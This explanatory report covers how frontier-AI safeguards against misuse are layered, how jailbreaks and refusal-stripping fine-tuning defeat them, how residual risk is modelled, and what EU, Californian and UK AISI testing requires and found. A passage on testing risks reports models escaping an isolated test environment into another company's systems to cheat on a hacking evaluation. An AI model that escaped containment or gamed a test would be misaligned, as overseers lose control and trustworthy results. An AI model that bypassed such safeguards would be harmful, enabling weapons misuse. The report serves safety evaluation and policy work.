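# Whether safeguards on frontier AI models hold against jailbreaks, and why risk is rated both before and after jailbreaking

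## Safeguards, jailbreaks and what a risk rating measures

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems of its day. The best-known families are Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT models and Google's Gemini. These models can write software, explain laboratory methods and find security holes in computer systems, and some of these abilities could help someone make a weapon or attack a hospital's network. Developers therefore add safeguards, meaning any measures intended to stop a model from giving dangerous help. A jailbreak is a prompting technique that gets past these safeguards.

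Nobody knows how to rule jailbreaks out. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), a post about the return of Claude Fable 5 after a suspension that June, concedes that full robustness is probably impossible for any AI model. A developer who wants to call a release safe therefore has to establish both how much the model would help an attacker without safeguards and how hard it is to get that help through them. This is why risk is rated both with and without safeguards.

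### The layers a request passes through

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes an imaginary developer's defences, which are close to those real companies use. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The defences apply to a request in roughly the following order.

Account and access checks come before any prompt. The developer may verify a customer's identity so that a banned user cannot simply open a new account. Some companies also adjust the model to the account. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), which describes the protections around its Astra model, says that accounts the company considers higher risk get a model that refuses more. An attacker cannot get past these checks with clever wording, and instead has to get and keep an account that looks ordinary. Access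 rules can also create a weakness. Anthropic lets some vetted customers use its models without the filters applied to other customers, so an attacker who stole such a customer's credentials would not need a jailbreak.

The input classifier comes next. A safety classifier is a separate, smaller AI system that reads requests and answers and blocks those it judges dangerous. At this stage it can check only the request, so a jailbreak must make a dangerous request look harmless to the classifier while keeping it understandable to the main model. A blocked request may still get an answer. When Fable 5's classifiers flag a request, for example, a weaker model answers instead.

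The jailbreak must also overcome the main model's refusal training, which teaches the model to decline dangerous requests. This layer is weak on its own. Anthropic says in its February 2026 risk report that many widely known jailbreaks get past the refusals of most current models unless classifiers of the kind just described protect those models.

If the model does comply, an output classifier checks the answer, so the attacker needs an answer that passes as harmless but is still useful. Anthropic found that checking requests and answers separately missed some attacks that hide the link between the two. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, its first classifiers had cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% on an unguarded model to 4.4%. A newer "exchange" classifier, which evaluates each answer together with its request, more than halved the successes that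 remained in red-teaming, in which people attack a system as an adversary would. In the version Anthropic now runs, a lightweight check on the model's internal computations screens all traffic and passes only suspicious exchanges to the more compute-intensive classifier.

Monitoring comes last, hours or weeks after the model answers. Staff and slower classifiers search stored traffic for patterns that no single request reveals, and the developer can ban the account, report the user to the police or retrain the classifiers on the new jailbreak. In its guidance *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, the UK AI Security Institute, the government body that tests frontier models, has a separate category, "maintenance safeguards", for measures that keep the other layers effective over time. To evade monitoring, an attacker must avoid suspicion for the whole project. It is unclear how much protection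 monitoring adds. Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that it had de-emphasised offline monitoring because the results were not actionable enough, but in June it began keeping all Fable 5 traffic for 30 days, partly to catch attacks spread over many requests.

Engineers call this arrangement defence in depth. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) recommends it, arguing that layering makes any system more robust. If three layers each missed one attack in ten independently, one in a thousand would get through all three. But the misses may not be independent. Input and output classifiers may be similar language models, and a disguise that fools one has a fair chance of fooling the other. A layer can also fail without an attacker. Anthropic's biological-weapons classifiers did not run on contractors' traffic for eleven months, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor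 chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

All of this applies only while the model stays on the developer's servers. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model. They can then run it without the developer's classifiers and monitoring, and can train it to stop refusing requests.

### One lucky answer, or a reusable key

Some jailbreaks work once, on one question, while a universal jailbreak is a single reusable method that works on most harmful requests in a domain, such as biology or hacking. Testers define the term differently. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research nonprofit FAR.AI counts a jailbreak as universal if it succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. Clymer and colleagues use a stricter definition, which requires the method to be trivial to apply and to yield the same answer that unrestricted access would.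 A method could meet FAR.AI's definition and fail theirs, so the meaning of "no universal jailbreak found" depends on the definition used.

The distance between a lucky answer and a reusable key can be very large. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes a public challenge in which people tried to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons past an early set of classifiers. On the first question, 339 people succeeded. Four of them got through all eight, after an estimated 33 hours of work at the least and 50 on average, and even someone with seven answers in hand needed three more hours or longer for the last. Judged by single answers, those classifiers leaked badly. Judged by universal jailbreaks, they held against nearly everyone. (They were also not the classifiers that Anthropic went on to deploy, which were smaller.)

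Which count matters depends on the crime. Anthropic expects that a person without expertise who tried to make a biological weapon would need dozens of answers over weeks or months. If that person had to find a new jailbreak for each question, and each one worked nine times in ten, the chance of getting thirty answers in a row would be about 4%. Retrying helps, but each failure adds a blocked request to the account's record. With a universal jailbreak, the person would not need a new one for each question.

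The weak point in this reasoning is the premise that someone would need to ask questions for months. Anthropic admits that it cannot be confident of this, because someone might get a detailed plan in one sitting and carry it out without further help. It has less confidence in its safeguards for that case. Clymer and colleagues likewise find their own argument hard to justify where a few requests can lead to serious harm.

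### Three ways to test the same model

In a default test, testers put dangerous requests to the safeguarded model plainly, without trying to get round its refusals. A bad result is a serious failure because attackers wouldn't even need a jailbreak, but a good result is little evidence that the safeguards would stop someone who used one. In *ForesightSafety Bench* (2026), a collection of safety tests, eight well-known models gave harmful answers to between 0 and 4.33% of plain requests on average. When the testers added jailbreaks, some models held up and others did much worse. DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, which was already weak against plain requests, gave harmful answers 45.33% of the time.

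That second figure comes from an attacked test, in which testers try to jailbreak the safeguarded model. They usually report either the attack success rate, which is the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer under attack, or the share refused, which is roughly the remainder. OpenAI's Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's cyber jailbreak evaluations, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Both percentages apply only to the set of jailbreaks tested, and a new method could work much better than any in that set.

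The result also depends on how hard the testers work. In October 2026 Anthropic compared its own automated attacker with participants in its bug bounties, which pay outsiders to report jailbreaks. The comparison used eight questions and three generations of biological-weapons classifiers, and the automated attacker matched or beat the best human submission in all 24 combinations. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had run for weeks to months. The bounty results alone would therefore have made the classifiers look stronger than they were.

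In an unsafeguarded test, testers measure what the model can do with refusals and classifiers removed, often using a "helpful-only" version that developers train to answer everything. The result shows roughly how bad a complete failure of the safeguards would be, but not how likely one is. The score can still be too low, because it depends on elicitation, the effort testers make to draw out the most a model can do. A clumsy prompt or a missing tool makes the model look weaker than it would be when used by someone determined. A score also doesn't translate neatly into danger. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns of an "evaluation gap" between tests before release and real-world usefulness or risk.

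Anthropic's launch post for Fable 5 gives results from two different test conditions a few lines apart. A chart shows the safeguarded model making no progress on a set of hacking tasks. According to the caption, nobody tried to evade the safeguards, so this was a default test. The next paragraph reports that more than 1,000 hours of bounty hunting produced no universal jailbreak. This was an attacked test, and it is much better evidence of how the safeguards would hold against a determined adversary.

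Developers call results without safeguards "pre-mitigation" and results with them "post-mitigation", but these labels don't show whether testers tried to get around the safeguards. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, define a post-mitigation model by what the developer has done to it, such as training it to refuse or filtering its traffic. Plain questions and a month of attacks therefore both produce a post-mitigation result. Bowen and colleagues clearly had attacks in mind too, since they write of refusal "even under adversarial pressure" and warn that such tests give only a lower bound on the harm an adversary might cause. But a company can publish a near-zero score and correctly call it post-mitigation even if nobody tried to break the model.

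### Residual risk as a product

Residual risk is the risk that remains once one has counted the safeguards and their likely failures. A simple product shows what goes into it:

**extra successful attacks = attempts × added chance of success from the model × chance of obtaining a working jailbreak × share of ability retained × chance of escaping detection**

The added chance of success measures uplift, which is how much a model improves a person's chance of doing harm compared with the tools they already had. The share of ability retained is included because a jailbroken model may give worse answers. Researchers call this loss a jailbreak tax, and it seems to shrink as models improve. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured an average loss of 33.1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 7.7% for the stronger Opus 4.6.

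The numbers below are invented, to show the working. They describe no real model.

| Factor | Invented value | Where evidence could come from |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts in a year | 100 | Past attacks, expert judgement |
| Added chance of success from the model | 2 percentage points | Unsafeguarded tests |
| Chance of obtaining a working jailbreak | 5% | Attacked tests |
| Share of ability retained | 90% | Jailbroken answers set beside unsafeguarded ones |
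| Chance of escaping detection | 50% | Trials of monitoring and account bans |

This gives 100 × 0.02 × 0.05 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.045 extra successful attacks a year, or about one every 22 years. With no safeguards, the figure would be 100 × 0.02, or two a year. The default test has no row in the table. A clean score on that test only rules out the case in which asking without a jailbreak is enough.

If someone posts the jailbreak on a public forum, every attacker can get it. The 5% becomes 100%, and the result rises twentyfold, to 0.9 a year, even though the model and the people attacking it haven't changed. A rating of "low" can therefore go out of date within hours if it rests mainly on the scarcity of jailbreaks, but not if it rests on the model's limited ability.

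Clymer and colleagues build a more careful version, in which safeguards work as a delay. Let *a* be the number of attempts a year, *D* the damage from each success, *p(t)* the chance that an attempt succeeds after time *t*, and *f(t)* the distribution of the time that attackers are willing to spend. The yearly risk is then

*R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt*

The developer works this out for a world with the safeguarded model and for a world without the model, and the difference is the uplift. Safeguards make the attacker's project take longer. If a project needs 80 answers at four a day, it takes 20 days. If getting past the safeguards takes another 30 days, the attacker reaches the same point on day 50, and someone who would have given the project a month stops partway. The calculation uses the time red-teamers need to get harmful requests answered, which is more informative than recording only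 whether they succeed.

They also simulated the sudden arrival of a universal jailbreak. Risk rose gradually, rather than jumping at once as it does in the simple product, because attempts take time to carry out. It crossed the danger threshold after three months, so a developer who reacts within one month would have some time to spare. The three-month figure depends on example settings in what they call a toy model, and the simulation assumes that the new jailbreak attracts no new attackers.

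That assumption also points to the main fault of the simple product, which treats the five factors as independent. A public jailbreak may raise the number of attempts by tempting people who would otherwise never have tried. The developer also learns of it, and may then patch it and improve detection. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) reports a similar problem within a single attack. Its models score each step as a success or a failure, so they miss the partial successes that make a later step harder. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), which takes a similar approach, at least avoids false precision. It takes ranges from several experts and samples from them at random many times, which gives a spread of possible risks instead of one number.

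Averages can also mislead because attackers differ greatly. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, pictures each attacker on a ladder that already has some rungs, with the model adding a few more. If 5 of the 100 attackers in the invented example were certain to find a jailbreak and the other 95 never would, the average chance would still be 5%. But if the model also helped those five the most, by 10 percentage points each, the total would be 5 × 0.10 × 0.9 × 0.5, or 0.225. That is five times the earlier answer, even if the other attackers would gain so little that the average uplift stayed at 2 points. The average could equally overstate the total, if the people most skilled at jailbreaking already know enough to need little help.

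Nobody has good values for these factors for real attacks with biological or chemical weapons. Anthropic wrote in its 2025 safeguards report that it could not ground the risk in solid real-world statistics, so it chose instead to identify the most likely routes to harm and put significant obstacles in them. It therefore rates the risk in words rather than numbers, and people who disagree about whether the ratings are justified mostly disagree about which of the factors the evidence covers.

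## The 2025 proposal that companies publish results with and without safeguards

In March 2025 Bowen and colleagues at FAR.AI proposed that AI companies report evidence on two of these factors: what a model can do without its safeguards, and how well the safeguards work. Few companies reported both at the time. The models they tested are now outdated, but their argument doesn't depend on those models, and the European Union has since adopted a version of it.

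### Why one measurement is not enough

Suppose two safeguarded models each give useful answers to only two of a hundred dangerous chemistry questions, one because it lacks the chemistry knowledge to answer more and the other because its safeguards make it refuse. Their scores are the same, but the second model would become dangerous if its safeguards failed, while the first would stay harmless.

Safeguards can also fail without a jailbreak. Some developers sell a fine-tuning service, which lets customers train a model further on their own examples, and researchers have used such services to undo a model's refusals despite the developer's screening. A hacker or a disloyal employee could also steal the model's weights (its parameters) and run a copy without classifiers. If the model is open-weight, anyone can download the weights and do the same. In all these cases the attacker ends up with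 something close to the unsafeguarded model, which is why Bowen and colleagues want developers to measure what that model can do.

A developer who measures only a model's ability may learn that it could help with chemical weapons, but can't tell whether it would be safe to offer through an API, which lets customers' software send requests to the developer's servers. Bowen and colleagues also want developers to test refusals even when the model is too weak to be dangerous. If a weak model answers requests it should refuse, it does little harm, but the developer learns that the same safeguards won't be good enough for a stronger model.

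The two measurements together give four cases, each with different advice about release:

| | Model refuses dangerous requests | Model complies with dangerous requests |
|---|---|---|
| **Tests without safeguards find no dangerous ability** | Probably safe to release, through an API or as open weights | May still be safe to release, but the developer needs better safeguards before it releases a more capable model |
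| **Tests without safeguards find dangerous ability** | May be safe through a restricted API. The developer must protect the weights, and needs highly reliable safeguards before it offers fine-tuning | Not safe to release in any form until the safeguards are stronger |

The advice for a model that is capable but refuses is the most conditional, because it holds only while attackers can't get around the refusals. A company that puts biology classifiers around its model is in effect placing the model in this category.

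The "refuses" column doesn't separate tests under default conditions from tests under attack. Bowen and colleagues address this in their recommendations, which call for three evaluations instead of the two in their paper's title. They ask for tests of ability without safeguards, refusal, and "mitigation robustness", meaning how well the safeguards withstand jailbreaks, fine-tuning and, for open-weight models, direct access to the weights.

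### A demonstration on four models from 2024

Companies keep their unsafeguarded models private, so Bowen and colleagues had to estimate those models' ability indirectly. They used WMDP-Chem, a set of about 400 multiple-choice questions on chemistry that could help someone make a weapon. The questions are innocuous enough that safeguarded models almost never refuse them, so a safeguarded model's score should be close to what its unsafeguarded version would get. In an appendix test, five Llama models scored within two percentage points of their original results after fine-tuning had removed most of their refusals, which supports this way of estimating ability.

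To measure compliance, the researchers had GPT-4o, also one of the models under test, rewrite the questions as open-ended requests of the kind a poisoner or bomb-maker might make. They tested the models on the 39 requests that Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, classified as unsafe. An automated grader called StrongREJECT assessed whether each model had helped.

GPT-4o and OpenAI's o1 scored highest on the multiple-choice questions, with 70–75% correct. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 55% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 45%. GPT-4o complied with about half of the dangerous requests, and the other three models with 10–15%.

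In its summary, *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, FAR.AI places the models in the table using cut-offs of 60% for accuracy and 20% for compliance, and admits that both are arbitrary. By these cut-offs, GPT-4o is dangerous and poorly guarded, o1 is dangerous but well guarded, and the other two are safe on both counts. The paper also tries an accuracy cut-off of 80%, at which none of the four counts as dangerous. FAR.AI calls the exercise a proof of concept and "not a formal safety evaluation".

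That caveat is necessary because the numbers are imprecise. If a model complied with 5 of the 39 requests, or 13%, its true rate could be from about 6% to 27% because of sampling error alone, a range that includes the 20% cut-off. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 55% has a margin of error of about five points, which just reaches the 60% cut-off. The grader also made mistakes. It recorded one small Llama model in the appendix as refusing 84% of the dangerous requests and answering 18% correctly, which adds up to more than 100%. GPT-4o's compliance rate is still higher than the rest, since even the bottom of its range is above a third.

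The larger limitation is that the researchers measured compliance by making the 39 requests plainly, with no jailbreak. GPT-4o's result was still worrying, but o1's low compliance rate showed only that it usually refused plain requests. Bowen and colleagues generously interpret that rate as a sign of effective safeguards and suggest that o1 might be safe to offer through an API, though they add that OpenAI should look for attacks their test had missed.

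They also suggest that Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro "may be safe even as open-weight models". They are right to base this on the models' lack of dangerous abilities, because nothing else could make an open-weight release safe. But their only evidence was one multiple-choice chemistry test, which did not cover biology or hacking.

Their survey of what companies had published is more solid than the experiment. Google reported tests of Gemini 1.5 only with safeguards, and said refusals had become more frequent but gave no rate. Anthropic tested the abilities of "low-refusal" versions of its Claude 3 and 3.5 models, but never specified how often those versions refused and published no results with safeguards. Meta summarized its weapons tests of Llama 3.1 in a sentence that didn't make clear which version it had tested. DeepSeek published no safety evaluation of its V3 model. Only OpenAI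 published detailed results both with and without safeguards, for its o1 model.

How companies define "without safeguards" matters because leftover refusals make a model look less capable than it is. In a test of ability, a refusal usually counts as a failure. In one of its hacking studies, Meta described some models as running "without guardrails", yet they still refused some requests.

### Objections and replies

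Bowen and colleagues argue that evaluations should also help companies and governments plan, by showing whether safeguards are ready for the next model and how bad a failure would be. This is their reply to a developer who could object that one good argument for safety is enough, either that the model can't help anyone make a weapon even without safeguards or that the safeguards reliably hold. The reply isn't very strong for a weak model, since the developer could test refusals later, when they start to matter. It is much stronger for a capable model, because nobody can rule out a jailbreak and the developer therefore needs to know how much depends on the safeguards.

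Tests of models without safeguards may also overstate the danger, because the testers have a cooperative model and don't risk being banned. A real attacker has to get past the safeguards and still has to do the practical work. CSIS cites a study in which non-experts using a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people using only the internet. That large effect was on writing a protocol, not on producing a virus.

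An unsafeguarded score can exaggerate the likely harm because it ignores the safeguards, so it shouldn't be read as a forecast. A company can correct for this by also publishing the results of attacks on its safeguards. The score can also be too low if testers fail to draw out the model's full abilities, and a thief who has the weights can keep looking for better prompts and tools. Bowen and colleagues therefore advise treating such scores as lower bounds and leaving a margin for error. Neither problem is a reason to drop the unsafeguarded test.

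Publishing results could help attackers, if only by showing them which models are worth jailbreaking. Bowen and colleagues accept that some results should stay private. At a minimum, they want companies to say publicly whether a model has crossed a stated danger threshold, without giving its score. Companies would send the full results to a trusted government institute, which would publish a summary. CSIS likewise wants developers to disclose enough for auditors without publishing instructions that would enable misuse. The details of successful jailbreaks need this protection more than ability scores do, because a score doesn't reveal how to get past a safeguard. But if companies report only whether a model has crossed the threshold, the public can't distinguish a model just below it from one far below it.

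Testing models without safeguards also creates risks. A version that answers everything is what a thief would most like to steal, and the proposal would have more companies make one. Bowen and colleagues think that good security and restricted access can deal with this. But models can also break out during a test. In July 2026, as CSIS recounts, OpenAI disclosed that models being tested for hacking ability had escaped their isolated environment and entered the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, where they obtained information that helped them cheat on the test. Restricting which staff can use a model would not have prevented that. CSIS recommends better containment and network controls for such tests. This seems right, because a company that skipped the tests would still have the dangerous model and would know less about it.

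The hardest practical problem is that outsiders rarely get to test a model without safeguards. Bowen and colleagues couldn't, and they found that independent evaluators, including the UK government's institute, had mostly tested safeguarded versions. The public therefore has to rely on the company's own account of what its model can do. Bowen and colleagues want governments to require companies to give government safety agencies access. While the EU was drafting its rules, a submission in the German parliament's lobby register, *Stellungnahme Gutachten SG2502120009*, objected that giving outside evaluators "non-restrictive" access would "go far beyond the still-evolving norms".

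### What the EU now requires

The EU's AI Act leaves the details of testing to a Code of Practice. When Bowen and colleagues were writing, the second draft of the Code called for developers to compare a model's risk "both with and without safety and security mitigations", which was very close to their proposal. The wording changed in the final version, published in July 2025 and reproduced online in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. Under Measure 7.3, developers must give the AI Office, the European Commission body that oversees these models, a comparison of the risks "with safety and security mitigations implemented" and "with the model fully elicited".

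"Fully elicited" means more than having refusals removed. Appendix 3.2 calls for techniques that "minimise the risk of under-elicitation", such as fine-tuning, better prompts and more computing time for each task. At a minimum, testers must "match the model elicitation capabilities of misuse actors" relevant to the threat. This partly answers the objection about overstatement, because the minimum standard is what real attackers could get the model to do.

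The Code says testers should have access to the model version with the fewest safeguards, "such as a helpful-only model version, if it exists". Bowen and colleagues went further and wanted developers without such a version to make one.

Elicitation involves many small choices. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares the published practices of eight developers with Appendix 3.2. These practices include setting flexible limits on how much text a model may process in hacking tests, and counting a question in weapons tests as solved if any of five attempts succeeds. A company that allowed only one short attempt would report a lower score for the same model.

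Appendix 3.3 of the Code's Safety and Security chapter requires developers to assess their safeguards "including under adversarial pressure (e.g. fine-tuning attacks or jailbreaking)", and to do so in more depth the more the release decision depends on them. A company that relies on refusals and classifiers therefore can't satisfy the Code with a test in which nobody attacks them. When the company decides whether the risk is acceptable, it must also leave a safety margin that allows for "mitigations being circumvented, deactivated, or subverted".

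The Code also partly addresses the access problem. Developers normally have to bring in independent evaluators before release. After release, they must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards, and usually can't delay publication of the findings for more than 30 business days. A developer can skip the outside evaluation if the model is no riskier than one that has already gone through the process, or if an early search finds no qualified evaluators.

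The public gets much less information than the AI Office. Companies have to publish a summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce the risks, and the summary can be limited to "high-level descriptions" of the results. This arrangement resembles the confidential route that Bowen and colleagues suggested for sensitive findings, but outsiders can't check the comparison between results with and without safeguards.

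Signing the Code is voluntary. The Commission accepts it as one way to comply with the AI Act, and companies that don't sign must show their compliance by other means. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek are not on the list.

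The underlying legal duties took effect in August 2025, with enforcement to begin a year later, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Commission can now evaluate models itself, restrict access to them and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* adds that developers of models the Act treats as posing "systemic risk" got extra questions about their specific obligations.

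### California's law and the companies' own policies

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, requires more disclosure and less testing. It took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). The main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) requires them to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including how they use third parties to assess "the effectiveness of mitigations of catastrophic risks". With each new model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments and the results.

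These provisions don't mention elicitation or jailbreaks, and they don't require developers to publish results with and without safeguards. A developer whose framework promises only default tests could apparently comply by running those. Developers may also redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, as long as they describe and justify the redactions where they can.

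Two other parts of the law have more force. A large developer must write, implement and comply with its framework, so a voluntary promise to test without refusals becomes legally binding once it is in the framework. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A company that presented a default test as proof that its model resists jailbreaks might break that rule, although the law exempts reasonable statements made in good faith.

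New York and Illinois have since enacted frontier AI laws too (American Enterprise Institute, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026). Federal law could still override state laws, and in June Roll Call covered one such proposal in *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). But in November, *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) still discussed the choices California faces as it implements its law.

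Because SB 53 leaves so much to the frameworks, the companies' own wording matters. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compares twelve published policies as they stood that December. Seven include commitments on elicitation, which vary a good deal. Anthropic told its testers to "assume that jailbreaks and model weight theft are possibilities" and therefore test models without safety training. OpenAI promised to test a version with "a negligible rate of safety-based refusals" and the best available supporting software, but still regarded any single result as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling". Google DeepMind's commitment was weaker. The company said it would "seek to equip the model with appropriate scaffolding", meaning supporting software and tools, and didn't mention refusals.

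The policies also differed on whether to test the safeguards themselves. Amazon said it would re-evaluate models after adding safeguards, and would hold back a model if the safeguards couldn't adequately reduce the risk, for example by stopping malicious users from reliably getting it to use a dangerous ability. In biology and chemistry, xAI required a model to answer fewer than one in twenty restricted questions before release. This condition measures compliance rather than ability, so a model could meet it by knowing none of the answers or by usually refusing to give them, even if it knew them all.

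Companies can rewrite these policies, and some of the wording may have changed since December 2025. Under SB 53, a large developer that makes a material change, such as dropping a promise to test its models without refusals, must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

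## The UK AI Security Institute's attempts to break safeguarded models

The European and Californian rules leave the public with little detail about how safeguards fare against skilled attackers. Much of what outsiders know comes from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which tests models in voluntary partnership with their developers. By December 2025, the institute had found a universal jailbreak in every system whose safeguards it had attacked, but this took its experts hours on some newer systems, up from minutes on earlier ones.

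### How the institute tests

Xander Davies leads the institute's red team. According to OpenAI, the institute combined specialists in attacking AI with specialists in biosecurity to test safeguards against biological weapons. It needs both because a model that has stopped refusing may still give a wrong answer, which a biosecurity specialist can recognize. The attackers also use software. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a New York Times report, describes a session in which an unnamed model refused to explain how to make a lethal mixture. The team then ran a program that sent it thousands of prompts, and the model eventually gave a list of materials and a recipe.

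Developers let the team see far more than a customer can. OpenAI supplied prototypes of its biology safeguards, its internal policy on biological misuse and helpful-only versions of its models. It also switched off some protections during testing so that the team could test others separately. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report for a family of models released that July, describes similar access. The team could read the reasoning of the AI monitor that decides whether to block an answer, and could see the classifiers' verdicts as they came in. Engineers call this grey-box access because it falls between an ordinary user's view and full knowledge of the system. The institute's testers should find weaknesses sooner than an outside attacker, because they can learn which layer stopped a request and why, while the attacker may learn only that it failed.

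The team reports what it finds, the developer changes the safeguards, and the team attacks again. Anthropic says in *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* that the institute and its American counterpart exposed blind spots in its filters and challenged its assumptions about what evidence it needed and how fast it could respond to a new attack.

The team mainly looks for universal jailbreaks. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published that December, describes a universal jailbreak as "a recipe you can use to consistently get out harmful, accurate information". In UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, also from December 2025, the institute reports that its jailbreaks extracted forbidden information almost as accurately as a similarly capable model with no safeguards would have given it. The institute looks for a high rate of compliance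 as well as accuracy, but the report gives no percentage for compliance, so its standard can't be compared exactly with FAR.AI's cut-off of three quarters.

### Why the institute counts hours

The institute records how much working time its experts need to find a universal jailbreak. If every test ends in a jailbreak, a list of successes and failures can't distinguish a system broken in minutes from one that holds for a day. Such a list also depends on the testers' patience, since a team that always gave up after an hour would record some systems as secure that a more persistent team would break. Clymer and colleagues' calculation of risk also depends on times like these.

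Davies calls time "a pretty rough metric" and says his team is working on better ones. The result depends on who attacks, what they already know and how much of the system they can see. By the end of 2025, the institute's experts had spent two years developing methods, and the total for any one model doesn't include those years. Human hours also leave out computing, so a team that runs a search program overnight will seem to have worked very little.

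Luck also affects how long it takes to find a jailbreak. If an expert had the same small chance of finding one in every minute of work, the times for two equally strong systems would still differ by a factor of 40 or more in about one pair of tests in 20. Real attacks are less random than that, but one measured time per system is still a weak basis for comparison.

### From ten minutes to seven hours

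The Trends Report and Davies's talk contain three comparisons between models or types of request. The institute doesn't name any of the models.

| What differed | Shorter time | Longer time | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release date: two leading systems released six months apart, both attacked for help with biological misuse | 10 minutes (earlier system) | Over 7 hours (later system) | About 40 |
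| Type of request: one model | 10 minutes (other harms) | 5 hours (biological misuse) | About 30 |
| Developer: recent models from different companies | 30 minutes | 5 hours | About 10 |

The Trends Report's figure of "40 times" comes from the comparison of release dates. Seven hours is 42 times ten minutes, which the institute rounds to about 40. The figure covers two systems released between 2024 and 2025, and only requests about biological misuse.

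The expert spent the ten minutes finding and applying an attack that was already public, and the seven hours developing a new one. Part of the gap therefore exists because the later system required a new attack. That is a real improvement, because most people would try public attacks. But nobody knows how long the expert would have needed to develop a new attack on the earlier system, and it could have been much longer than ten minutes. The two systems may also come from different companies, in which case the gap partly reflects differences between developers. The gap probably isn't due to luck alone, but one pair of times isn't enough to establish how fast safeguards in general were improving.

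Most of the improvement was in biology. Davies's five-hour figure applied to what he calls a narrow category of biological requests, while jailbreaking the same model for other kinds of harm took about ten minutes. Companies had built extra defences for biology. UK AISI suggests that a subject with fewer harmless uses may also be easier to defend, since the developer can block more requests without hindering ordinary customers. Hacking is harder to defend against because people who repair security holes ask many of the same questions as people who exploit them. Protection was inconsistent even within a single category of misuse, and models answered some malicious requests without any jailbreak.

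Safeguards also varied widely in strength between developers. Basic, publicly available jailbreaks broke some recent systems, while others took specialists many hours to break. UK AISI attributes this mostly to how much effort each company put into its defences and which of its systems it chose to protect best. Open-weight models were about as quick to break as the least protected closed models.

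Greater capability did little by itself to protect models. In a public competition that UK AISI ran with Gray Swan, an AI security testing company, people attacked AI models in a range of situations. UK AISI compared each model's resistance with its score on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The correlation was weak (R² = 0.097), with GPQA scores accounting for only about a tenth of the variation in resistance. Davies points out that the trend is slightly positive, though far smaller than the fortyfold change in the other comparison, and that GPQA is a flawed measure of capability. The competition also measured how often attacks worked, not how long it took to find a universal jailbreak. The result is still a good reason not to expect the next model to be safer just because it is more capable. UK AISI warns that a more capable model may even be easier to attack if it can follow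 exchanges that a weaker monitoring model can't.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) provides a later example. With the production classifiers switched off, GPT-6 Luna, the fastest and most cost-efficient model in its family, refused 73.8% of a set of jailbreak prompts about high-risk biology. GPT-5.6 Sol, the flagship of the previous family, refused 5.8%. The comparison favors Luna because OpenAI's attackers had generated the prompts to beat earlier models, and OpenAI thinks some of Luna's high scores may come from a general tendency to refuse. But OpenAI had also introduced new robustness training between the two models, and the result fits Davies's view that safeguards get better when companies work on them.

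### The tests of 2026

The results published in 2026 helpfully name the models. OpenAI's reports on them cover hacking, one of the areas outside biology where the institute had seen much less progress.

Before OpenAI released GPT-5.5 that spring, the institute tested the model's safeguards against misuse for hacking. In six hours, experts developed a universal jailbreak that got the model to comply with every malicious request OpenAI had supplied, including in tasks where the model acts over many steps. (The Star also reports about six hours for OpenAI's "newest ChatGPT", presumably from the same test.) OpenAI then made several changes to the safeguards, but the institute couldn't verify that the final setup blocked the jailbreak, because the version OpenAI sent for checking had a configuration problem.

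The jailbreak mattered because GPT-5.5 was good at hacking. To test the model's abilities, the institute had access to both the normal version and one with reduced refusals, as Bowen and colleagues had wanted for outside evaluators. In one of ten attempts, GPT-5.5 completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network that had no active defenders. The same attack would take an expert an estimated 20 hours.

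The institute tested GPT-5.6 through several rounds of attack and repair, and found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round, often within hours. Some kept working through long tasks, such as finding security holes and writing code to exploit them, and seemed to leave the model's abilities intact. OpenAI says that by launch it had worked to reproduce and mitigate each jailbreak the institute reported. The institute expects more testing would turn up similar ones.

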